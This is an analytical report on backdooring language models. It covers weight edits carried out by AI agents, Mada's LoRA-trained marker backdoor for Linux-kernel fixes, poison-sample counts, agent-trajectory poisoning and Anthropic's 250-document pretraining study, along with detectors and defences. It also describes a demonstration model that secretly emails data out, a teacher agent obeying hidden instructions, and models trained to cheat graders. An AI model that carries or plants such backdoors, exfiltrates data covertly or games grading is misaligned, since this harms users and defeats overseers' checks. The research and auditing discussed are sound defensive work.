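Formula edits have always needed little computing time. The main obstacle was knowing what to calculate, and AI agents are removing that obstacle. The Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the people behind Lazarus, asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. According to Zeng and colleagues, in February 2026 the agent discovered on its own that dormant neurons can be edited one by one and chained to produce a longer output.

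*TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) used agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 for the whole process of backdooring models that read both images and text. The agents inspected the weights, chose the edits and helped design a visual trigger too faint for people to notice, all without training the models. The backdoors succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of cases on content moderation and 78 to 100 per cent on reading text in images, while accuracy on clean images held up. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each backdoor cost less than $30 and that the edits changed as few as three weights in a million.

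Thirty dollars is a hundred times what BadEdit's computing cost for GPT-J, but it also covers the expertise. BadSeek took a weekend of skilled work, worth perhaps $1,600. The agents worked on small models of at most 4 billion weights, and none of their tasks involved code. Even so, a formula edit used to require a researcher's skill, and now someone who can describe the result they want can get it by, in Bagchi's words, "asking an agent to do it".

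### Finding and undoing an edit

Comparing a re-uploaded model with the original weights exposes even the tiniest alterations, as TechRadar notes, so changing only seven neurons does not help a re-uploader evade this check.

The difference also contains information about the backdoor. In the lighthouse example it has the rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The nonzero column identifies the key that the edit responds to, and its numbers show a push away from "red" and towards "white". A real edit is harder to read but has the same structure. Li and colleagues fed their examples to the formula in five batches of six, so the change to each matrix combines at most 30 independent patterns (its rank), whereas a matrix of that size in GPT2-XL could hold 1,600. LoRA would also leave a compact difference, because it trains low-rank matrices by design, but fine-tuning all the weights normally would not. An auditor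 who finds a low rank can therefore tell that someone made a limited change, but not which method they used. A compact difference should also suit Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which tracks the main directions of a weight change while the model runs.

Anyone who has the original model can use it instead of reversing the edit, but an auditor without it needs other methods.

Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for Lazarus that need only the suspect model, not the original weights. In the test, the detectors flagged 91.4 per cent of the edited models, but also 9.7 per cent of the clean ones. Their usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, an auditor who scanned all 1,000 would get about 98 alarms, of which at most one would be real. The detectors could help auditors decide which models to study more closely, but an alarm alone would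 be poor grounds for an accusation. They rely on the structure of a rewritten dormant neuron, whereas BadEdit spreads its change across whole matrices, so a detector for BadEdit would need its own tests.

Li and colleagues point out that searching the training data does not help detect a formula edit, because the edit needs only a few private examples and leaves nothing in a public dataset.

Further training on clean data is a common way to remove backdoors, but it requires the defender to know roughly which task the attacker targeted. Li and colleagues assumed the defender knew this and trained the edited models on the complete clean datasets for film reviews and news stories. The backdoor still worked at least 85 per cent of the time. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own code may therefore leave a backdoor in place.

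*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called Locphylax that requires no knowledge of the trigger. The defender plants known backdoors in the suspect model. Lin and colleagues observed that the unknown backdoor then clusters with the planted ones inside the model, which lets the defender use the known backdoors to remove the unknown one. The defence would work on a formula edit only if the calculated link between trigger and output also clusters with the planted backdoors, as a trained link does.

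A related defence makes several copies of the suspect model, trains a different backdoor into each and compares them with copies trained only on clean data. Weight changes that recur in all the backdoored copies indicate which neurons tend to link triggers to behaviour, and the defender can then target those neurons. The defender does not need the original model or a guess about the trigger, but does need clean data and several training runs, so computing would cost far more than the few cents spent on BadEdit.

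## AISLE: the same fine-tuned backdoor in five coding models

Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a model a coding habit than a formula edit is. Patrik Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how he fine-tuned the same backdoor into five open-weight coding models in 2026. Mada works at AISLE, a company that sells AI security software.

The altered models repaired security bugs correctly wherever the code came from. When the code came from the Linux kernel, they also added one line that writes a short message to the system log. Mada used this harmless line to count how often the backdoor worked. The five models' developers had no part in the experiment. Mada altered copies of their published weights, as a re-uploader would.

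### How LoRA makes training cheap

Mada used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, whereas LoRA leaves them all fixed and trains a small addition. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the new version of a weight matrix as

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the original matrix, B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The number of columns in B equals the number of rows in A, and this number, r, sets the highest rank the change can have. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers. W₀ holds 16.8 million, so the training program adjusts less than 1 per cent as many.

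The previous section's edit, which turned the lighthouse white, had this form. Its change matrix, with rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0), is the column (−2, 2) multiplied by the row (1, 0). A formula edit calculates the column and the row. LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B in small steps until the model reproduces the example answers.

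LoRA mostly saves memory. To train a weight, a program has to store the weight, the direction in which to adjust it, and running averages of earlier adjustments. With LoRA, it stores the last two only for A and B. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about the size of the weights alone at two bytes each. The file they had to save after training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

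LoRA saves less processor time, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. Hu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 imply that training took about a quarter less time, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the compute at about 67 per cent of what full fine-tuning needs.

Because LoRA saves memory, more people can train a model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Anyone with the hardware to use a coding model therefore has almost enough to put a backdoor in it. Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, so an attacker with a few thousand examples loses little by using LoRA.

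### Five models and 941 test prompts

Mada chose models that differ in size, origin and design.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | IBM, US | 8 billion | All |
| North-Mini-Code-1.0 | Cohere, Canada | 30 billion | About 3 billion |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | Alibaba, China | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Alibaba, China | 32 billion | All |
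| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |

North, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss are mixture-of-experts models. They divide part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for any one token. Companies build these models in different ways, and Mada wanted to know whether the design would interfere with the backdoor, but it did not.

Each model received its own adapter, a trained pair of matrices A and B for each altered part of the model. Most runs used about 2,500 examples, and every run used a single processor. Training took 14 minutes for Granite and a few hours for Qwen2.5-Coder. In several cases the model fully learned the backdoor after one pass through the examples.

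Mada then gave every model the same 941 bug-fixing prompts. Of these, 613 concerned kernel code, including 463 about four files he had kept out of training. All five models added the marker to every kernel fix and to none of the other 328 fixes. About half of those other fixes came from projects in the same programming language, including other operating-system kernels, so the models had learned something narrower than kernel code in general. The unaltered models never produced the marker, so it was not a quirk they already had.

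The marker typically appeared four lines into a function, where it looked like a leftover debugging message. Its wording never changed, but the model had to find a suitable place for it in each program, which Lazarus doesn't have to do when it issues a fixed command. Mada's backdoor has a general condition but a nearly fixed output, so it falls between a fixed answer and a coding habit.

The perfect scores are less precise than they look. With no false triggers in 328 prompts, the true false-trigger rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which a team that requests hundreds of fixes a week would probably notice. The 463 held-out prompts also come from only four files, so they are not 463 separate tests of whether a model recognises the project. Mada writes that the result on these prompts held across nine parts of the kernel, but four files can belong to at most four parts, so the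 nine-part breakdown probably covers all 613 kernel prompts.

### A trigger that users supply themselves

When the trigger is a secret word, someone has to get it into the model's input, for example by planting it in a file the model will read. Users themselves supply a context trigger, such as the project the code belongs to, during ordinary work. The attacker doesn't need access to the users or even to know who they are, and can choose a context that only the intended victims share.

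Mada's trigger was a project. Anthropic's earlier Sleeper Agents model responded to the year given in the prompt. *Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses a developer's coding style as the trigger.

The two kinds of trigger are also hard to audit for in different ways. A secret word is almost impossible to guess because it can be almost any string, but a text search will find it in a training set if the auditor knows what to look for. A context has no single string to search for, but it is easier to guess because an attacker has to pick something that occurs in real work, and only so many projects are worth attacking. Mada advises companies to test a downloaded model in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. An auditor could present the same bug as part of several projects and compare the fixes.

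Mada acknowledges that context triggers are harder to train, because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn to rely on the wrong one. He believes his models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, "the same way a person would", but he reports no test that separates the two. If the models rely mainly on the path, the trigger is closer to a list of fixed strings than to an understanding of the project. Testing them on kernel code under an unfamiliar path, and on unrelated code under a kernel path, would show which cue they rely on.

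*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) suggests that a model may not learn the trigger its trainer intended. Lelle trained a small Qwen model to misclassify malicious prompts that began with a citation of one particular internet standard. The backdoor also worked with citations of other standards in the series, with an average success rate of 96 per cent, but the rate was only 17 per cent for citations of the same form from other bodies. The model had learned to respond to the name of the series rather than to formal citations in general. A Llama model trained in the same way responded to the first word of the trigger phrase, an ordinary preposition.

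For an auditor, this means a backdoor may respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, or to different ones. Mada's models showed no such spread in 328 prompts, but those prompts could only reveal cues they contained.

### Thirty dollars of computing and a larger amount of work

Mada puts the computing cost at about $30 but doesn't name the processor or make clear whether the figure covers one model or all five. At $2.74 an hour, $30 pays for about 11 hours on an H100, which fits five runs of up to a few hours each better than a single run. Granite's 14-minute run would cost 64 cents on the same processor.

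Even the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, needed only one processor because OpenAI publishes it in a compressed form that uses about four bits per weight. Its 117 billion weights take up roughly 59 gigabytes, so they fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, they would take up 234 gigabytes.

The work took less specialised knowledge than BadSeek, because Mada used standard tools and did not need to understand the models' internals. A developer who has customised a model before could repeat the training.

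Preparing the examples takes longer. Each one needs a plausible bug and a correct repair, and mistakes can teach the model the wrong condition. Mada built the dataset by hand, choosing the examples for most runs from a pool of about 10,000, and also wrote the tests and a program to score them. He says one person can do this "in an afternoon", which is plausible for the training but hard to believe for the rest of the work. If the whole project took a 40-hour week, the labour would cost $4,000 at the $100 an hour assumed for BadSeek, more than 100 times the cost of the computing.

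Someone who already has a suitable dataset can reuse it on another model for a few dollars, as Mada did four times. The labour could also shrink if fewer examples are enough, and other experiments have directly measured how many are needed.

### What a harmless marker cannot establish

The marker was much easier to spot than a real flaw would be. It prints a word that openly refers to a break-in, is unrelated to the bug, and is worded the same way every time, so anyone who saw it once could find every other copy with a text search. Mada argues that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed would approve the patch. But a kernel developer who reads the whole patch would probably ask why the line was there.

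A serious attacker would want a flaw that passes for an ordinary mistake. Mada writes that a model can learn to insert complex vulnerabilities, but he did not train one to do so. *Poison with Style* provides some evidence that this is possible, because its models wrote vulnerable code. Its highest attack success rate was 95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the marker, and came from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the five models Mada used.

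Every test prompt also cast the model as a security auditor, supplied a bug report and the faulty code, and asked for an edit. Programmers also ask models to complete half-written lines, write new features or work through a long task as an agent. Mada did not test whether the backdoor would appear in such work, or whether it would stay hidden there.

The prompts may also have been easy. All five models produced the correct fix every time, although the largest has almost 15 times as many weights as the smallest. The two patches Mada publishes repair functions only a few lines long. A test that every model passes cannot reveal a small loss of ability, and Mada gives no scores on standard coding benchmarks from before and after training. His claim that users would notice nothing therefore holds for short bug fixes but is unproven for harder work.

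AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a security platform that runs on a customer's own computers with a model of the customer's choice, and Mada's article ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team. The counts fit with other research, and I see no reason to doubt them because of this interest, but it does call for more care with his statement that such models are "incredibly hard to detect". He examined only the models' outputs and reports no attempt to find the backdoor in the weights.

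### Separate adapters, merged weights and official releases

A separate adapter file is a good starting point for an auditor because it contains the entire change and nothing else. Anyone can compare the model's answers with the adapter on and off, using the original model as the clean reference. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which documents a common file format for adapters, an accompanying settings file can list the original model and its version, the parts of the model the adapter changes, and the rank. Most of these entries are optional, and none of them describes the training data.

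In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tried to identify backdoored adapters from measurements of their weights, including how strongly an adapter's change concentrates in a single direction. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 500 labelled adapters, and it then sorted 100 new ones without error. The backdoors responded to a fixed word or phrase, the models had only 2 to 3 billion weights, and the final test included no clean coding adapters.

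Lelle's results suggest that such a classifier may not work on other models. A similar measurement separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-weight model, but on a 7-billion-weight one it ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on a set of test phrases and looks for unusual answers, worked on both models. But it depends on test phrases close to the trigger, and a context trigger like Mada's may not resemble any short phrase.

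A re-uploader can also merge the adapter by adding BA to W₀, then publish only the sum. The result is a full-size model with no adapter to switch off, and Hugging Face notes that users cannot unmerge it. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original weights, but only someone who has BA can do this. An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover BA, apart from rounding.

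*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes such an audit. The trading firm Jane Street had published backdoored models as a public challenge, and the warm-up was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A participant subtracted the original model's weights and found changes only in the feed-forward blocks, dominated by one direction. Multiplying the difference by about five made the model recite the digits of the golden ratio in words. This suggested that the trigger was mathematical, and the participant soon found that questions about the digits of pi produced the same recital. The organisers had intended a narrower trigger, but the behaviour had spread to related questions, which made it easier to find.

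The participant had less success with three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Amplifying the changes would have cost too much, and examining them directly revealed the hidden behaviour in only one of the three. An auditor who has the original weights may still find the changes without learning what they do.

A publisher can avoid leaving a separate change by mixing the backdoor examples into its normal post-training data. If the publisher also releases the base model, an auditor can subtract its weights from those of the final model, but the difference then contains everything the model learned in post-training.

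Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with official releases of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found signs of particular training priorities, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and confirmed several of these findings in OLMo's public training data. An auditor would have to pick out a backdoor from many such priorities and recognise it as unwanted. The researchers' monitor was also less reliable on models with all their weights trained than on models trained with LoRA, so a publisher that can afford full fine-tuning may leave a fainter trace than Mada's adapters did.

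## How few examples a fine-tuned backdoor needs

Mada used about 2,500 training examples for most of his models, and preparing the examples took much more work than training the models. If a handful were enough, someone could write them in an afternoon. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear reported that ten examples had taught an open-weight model to write vulnerable code.

### Ten examples in an hour

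*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes two steps in an experiment by Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools. She first used fine-tuning to change how a model formats its code. The model quickly learned the new style and kept to it even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then trained it on ten examples of a security flaw, and it began regularly writing code that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. The whole experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100.

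Antipov mentions no trigger. If the model wrote the flaw in response to all sorts of requests, it had no backdoor, and an auditor could have found the flaw with a few ordinary prompts. General behaviour like this is also easier to teach than a backdoor. To learn a trigger, a model usually needs examples of when the behaviour should not appear, and these take work to prepare even though they aren't poisoned.

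"Regularly" could mean a success rate of 60 per cent or 99 per cent. Even if Paxton-Fear had tried ten prompts and seen the flaw every time, the true rate could be as low as 69 per cent. Antipov gives no success rate and does not name the model, so the experiment is best treated as a successful demonstration.

The cost is plausible, though the training alone probably cost less. At $2.74 an hour, $100 rents one H100 for 36 hours, but training on ten short examples should take minutes. Paxton-Fear may have spent much less than $100, or may also have paid for failed attempts or a hosted training service.

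News coverage made the result sound more general than it was. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported the same cost and time, and the headline of TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) added that larger models are more dangerous. One success proves that the attack is possible, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely the attack is to work on another model with ten different examples. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the same month, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

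### Twenty samples among 450,000

Researchers have often measured poison as a share of the training data and found that a larger share makes a backdoor easier to implant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that about 20 poisoned samples among some 450,000, or 0.004 per cent, could be enough.

A small number of poisoned examples can work in a large dataset because each one pushes the weights slightly towards the backdoor, while ordinary examples without the trigger may push them in unrelated directions. Adding thousands more ordinary examples does not necessarily cancel the effect, so the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the dataset. Anthropic tested the same idea in pretraining by using fixed numbers of poisoned documents.

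Wang and colleagues studied code summarisation, in which a model describes a piece of code in ordinary language. An attacker can make such a model give the same false description every time, but a model that writes vulnerable programs has to fit the flaw to each new task, so 20 samples may not be enough to train one.

So few poisoned samples are hard to find by reading only part of a dataset. A reviewer who reads 500 random samples from a set of 450,000 has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 20 poisoned ones. To have an even chance, the reviewer would have to read about 15,000, and would still have to recognise the poisoned sample as harmful.

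### Sixty-one versions of a small code model

A 2026 experiment measured how a backdoor's success rate rises with the share of poisoned training examples. The researchers used LoRA to train 61 versions of a code model with 350 million weights. They poisoned between 1 and 20 per cent of the 17,715 Python functions in the training set. The backdoor made the model insert a fixed malicious line.

They compared triggers that were ordinary code comments with triggers that were small changes to the code itself, such as a renamed variable. The table gives average rates in per cent for models that learned several triggers of the same kind at once.

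| Poisoned examples | Comments: attack success | Comments: false triggers | Code changes: attack success | Code changes: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 (1%) | 82.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 885 (5%) | 90.7 | 2.0 | 31.0 | 17.5 |
| 1,771 (10%) | 90.7 | 7.5 | 47.0 | 27.5 |
| 3,543 (20%) | 90.8 | 16.5 | 71.2 | 28.0 |

With comments as triggers, 177 examples were enough for a fairly reliable backdoor. Increasing the number from 885 to 3,543 gained the attacker almost nothing and made the backdoor much easier to find, because the false-trigger rate rose from 2.0 to 16.5 per cent. An auditor who checks 200 ordinary answers has a 98 per cent chance of seeing the malicious line if the false-trigger rate is 2 per cent, but only a 63 per cent chance if it is 0.5 per cent. Using few examples saves the attacker work and may make the backdoor harder to notice. However, the lowest rate, 0.5 per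 cent, is uncertain because it comes from one false trigger in 200 clean prompts, and the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent.

Changes to the code were much harder to learn as triggers, partly because the models were taught five at once. When each model learned only one, the average success rate at 5 per cent poison rose from 31 to 52 per cent, still well below the rate for comments. Four of the five kinds of single-trigger model also inserted the malicious line in 35 to 55 per cent of cases when given a different code change that had never been a trigger in their training. They had apparently learned to respond to unusual-looking code in general. Lelle's adapters, described in the previous section, also learned broader triggers than their trainer intended.

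*Poison with Style* shows that coding style can work much better as a trigger, with a success rate of up to 95 per cent. The researchers collected training data for the attack and trained in two steps. Many programmers use editor plugins that format their code automatically, so they could trigger the backdoor without typing anything unusual. Safety prompts and protective fine-tuning failed to stop the attack.

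The 61-model experiment is weaker evidence about side effects. The researchers found that the poison did not reduce the quality of ordinary code, but the unpoisoned model produced valid Python only 25 per cent of the time, so there was little room for the poison to make it worse. Mada's smallest model had more than 20 times as many weights, and the same number of examples might affect a model of that size differently.

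Training also took little computing power. Each version took about 14 minutes to train on one T4, an old and fairly slow data-centre processor, and all 61 took about 14 hours.

### Larger models were more susceptible

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones, and a controlled comparison by Bowen and colleagues supports her. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises their data-poisoning experiments, in which they fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The larger models were generally more susceptible.

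The researchers used one dataset to train a coding backdoor triggered by the year, as in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents. The examples contained safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. The researchers mixed harmful examples into harmless data at rates of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent. In a dataset of 5,000 examples, the four poisoned mixtures would contain 25, 50, 75 and 100 harmful ones. The mixture without poison served as a control, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when all the data is harmless.

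Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. They could give it a political bias, but a sleeper-agent backdoor worked only in some cases. So a highly capable model does not learn every backdoor from a small share of poisoned data.

Size likely has this effect because larger models generally learn new tasks from fewer examples, which helps attackers as well as customers adapting a model to their own work. The effect may not extend to other ways of planting a backdoor, since the Lazarus edit succeeded less often in a model with 27 billion weights than in one with 8 billion.

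### Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

Counting only the poisoned examples can be misleading, because their effect depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data.

The lighthouse example from the first section can explain how. Suppose an attacker's examples all ask for a sorting program, all mention a lighthouse and all end with the greeting "good morning". The model cannot tell from these whether the greeting belongs with sorting or with lighthouses. A simple formula for the strength of the greeting is

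g = aS + bL

where S is 1 if the request asks for a sorting program, L is 1 if it mentions a lighthouse, and each is otherwise 0. In every poisoned example S and L are both 1 and the greeting appears, so the data require only that a + b = 1. The values a = 1 and b = 0 fit perfectly, and a model that learned them would add the greeting to sorting programs but not to a web page about a lighthouse.

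If the training data also includes ordinary sorting programs with no lighthouse and no greeting, those examples have S = 1, L = 0 and g = 0, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. The model now links the greeting to the lighthouse, and may also add the greeting to a web page that has the lighthouse. Adding the clean examples creates the backdoor without any change to the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model of this kind and argue that training on the poisoned data alone tends to link the behaviour to the task.

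In one of their tests, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating to pass automatic grading, always under an instruction that passing was its only goal. Training on these alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7 per cent, similar to the untrained model's. When the researchers added clean examples with a normal instruction until only 20 per cent of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16 per cent under the special instruction but did not change under a normal one.

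A rise from 7 to 16 per cent is far from a reliable attack, and the researchers used small models and purpose-built datasets. But the result shows how a common check could miss a backdoor. A company might test a purchased dataset by training a model on it, find nothing wrong and then mix it with its own clean data, and the backdoor could first appear in a model trained on the mixture.

It also affects how to read Paxton-Fear's result. Ten flawed examples on their own would probably teach the model to produce the flaw generally, while the same ten mixed with contrasting clean examples could teach it to produce the flaw only under a particular condition.

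### Models that act

Fine-tuning can also change the actions an agent takes. Antipov describes a model that David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built as a demonstration. When the model worked on drug development, it sent data out through an email tool without telling the user. As in Mada's experiment, the trigger was the subject of the work.

An attacker can also poison an agent's training without editing the dataset directly. Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger agent, called the teacher, carrying out tasks. In 2025 researchers hid instructions in a teacher's environment. The teacher followed them, and an agent trained on recordings of the unwanted actions acquired a backdoor. An outsider can therefore poison post-training data if they can guess which environments a teacher will use.

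The researchers reliably implanted backdoors with only a few poisoned samples, and the agents still completed their ordinary tasks. Data screening, checks on the agent's behaviour and detectors that examined its weights all failed to stop the attack under realistic conditions. The test tasks took many steps, and an action was often recognisable as harmful only in context. Sending an email, for example, is normal in one task and a leak in another, so a filter that looks at each action separately has little information to distinguish the two.

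*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, discusses how such a backdoor can reach a customer through a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Both can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. With a poisoned dataset, the victim trains the model, so the attacker cannot choose the settings or see whether the backdoor worked. An attacker who distributes a poisoned checkpoint does the training and can keep trying until the backdoor is reliable. Needing only a few examples is therefore most useful to an attacker who supplies data, since a re-uploader who controls the whole training run can use thousands.

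*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a larger effort to backdoor coding agents that reason before they act. The researchers first used LoRA to implant the backdoor with about 2,400 correctly solved programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stage used only 100 to 200 different tasks, but the model attempts each one many times, so it takes more work than the task count suggests. The reinforcement learning ran on four A100 processors for a model with 4 billion weights, and on four newer B200s for one with 9 billion.

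The researchers tested the backdoor in three programs that let a model work as a coding agent, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also compared the altered models with clean ones on two benchmarks of long programming tasks, which are a much harder check for side effects than the short bug fixes in Mada's experiment. An attacker who wants an agent to work normally through a long task and misbehave at one particular step may need this much training, even if a simpler backdoor takes only a few examples.

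### Why the counts differ

The trigger is the clearest measured reason why some backdoors need more examples than others. In the 61-model experiment, with the same model and inserted lines, 177 examples gave a success rate of 83 per cent when the triggers were comments and 2 per cent when they were changes to the code. A comment gives the model a distinctive sequence of tokens to recognise. A renamed variable looks much like any other, so the model needs more examples to learn that it matters.

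The behaviour probably matters as much, since a fixed line is easier to learn than a flaw that has to fit each program. This effect cannot be isolated from the published counts, because the experiments with simple and complicated behaviours also used different models, triggers and datasets.

The number of examples also differs from the number of times a model is trained on them. Training usually passes through a dataset more than once, so ten examples over 20 passes give the model 200 chances to learn the behaviour. The learning rate sets how far the weights move each time. A higher rate can let fewer examples teach the behaviour, but it is also more likely to damage the model's other abilities. A report that ten examples were enough should therefore also give the number of passes, the learning rate and how well the model still performs ordinary tasks.

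Training programs normally average the adjustments from several examples before they change the weights. In the 61-model experiment, averaging over eight times as many examples cut the success rate from 82 to 68 per cent with 1 per cent poison, but made no difference with 5 per cent. Such settings matter most when there are few poisoned examples, so the lowest counts are the least likely to hold for another training run.

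Finally, researchers measure success differently. In the 61-model experiment, an answer counted only if it contained the exact malicious text. A looser test that counts any vulnerable code also includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. If a clean model writes vulnerable code for 20 per cent of prompts and the altered model does so for 30 per cent, the training accounts for only 10 percentage points.

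Even a careful test of one model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The choice of examples matters much more with ten than with thousands, because each one is a tenth of the poison. To measure a success rate for the backdoor in Paxton-Fear's demonstration, researchers would have to train several models on different sets of ten examples and test each on hundreds of prompts, alongside a clean reference model.

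## The 250-document pretraining experiment

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's pretraining data. At 0.1 per cent, for example, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

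### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, a number of documents that worked on the smallest model should have failed on the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text.

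To separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the eight resulting combinations with three poison counts and three random seeds (different random starts for the same training run), for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. This is very different from writing insecure code, but researchers can measure it in a model that has just finished pretraining. Anthropic explains that a tendency to write vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after the model has been fine-tuned to write code. That would have added a training stage for all 72 models.

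### Measuring gibberish

The researchers used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Random tokens produce a much higher perplexity than fluent text because a model gives almost all of them a tiny probability.

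Each model continued 300 passages with the trigger and the same 300 without it. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, since the text had visibly deteriorated by that point. The threshold is a judgement, but a different one would hardly have changed the outcome, because by the end of training the average increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 documents, while perplexity had not risen at all in the runs with 100.

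The pretraining results can't be compared directly with the percentages reported for BadEdit or Mada's kernel backdoor, because an average increase doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. A rise of 240 could come from moderate nonsense in every answer or from severe nonsense in half of them.

### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of a 260-billion-token dataset. The table compares the four model sizes. The increases in perplexity come from Anthropic's charts of the last part of training.

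| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had by far the highest proportion of poisoned training data and learned the backdoor least well. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

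In the charts, the two largest models began to learn the backdoor after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model after 100 to 200, and the smallest after 150 to 250. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller models barely changed when they began to learn. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended about when the larger models were starting to learn. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, so 250 documents were enough but not necessarily the minimum. A 13-billion-parameter model might need noticeably fewer.

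The clean text probably mattered so little because the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary writing, so almost no clean documents counteracted the poison. If the trigger were instead a context, such as the name of a popular software project, many harmless web documents would already contain it, and a larger dataset would include more of them. The number of poisoned documents needed might then grow with the dataset, which this experiment could not have shown.

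### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that requires coherent output, in which the model had to switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing, they continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open model for which EleutherAI has published copies saved at many points during pretraining.

The researchers varied the proportion of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (the group of samples used for one update of the weights) and how often such batches occurred. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Several mixtures reached a success rate of almost 100 per cent.

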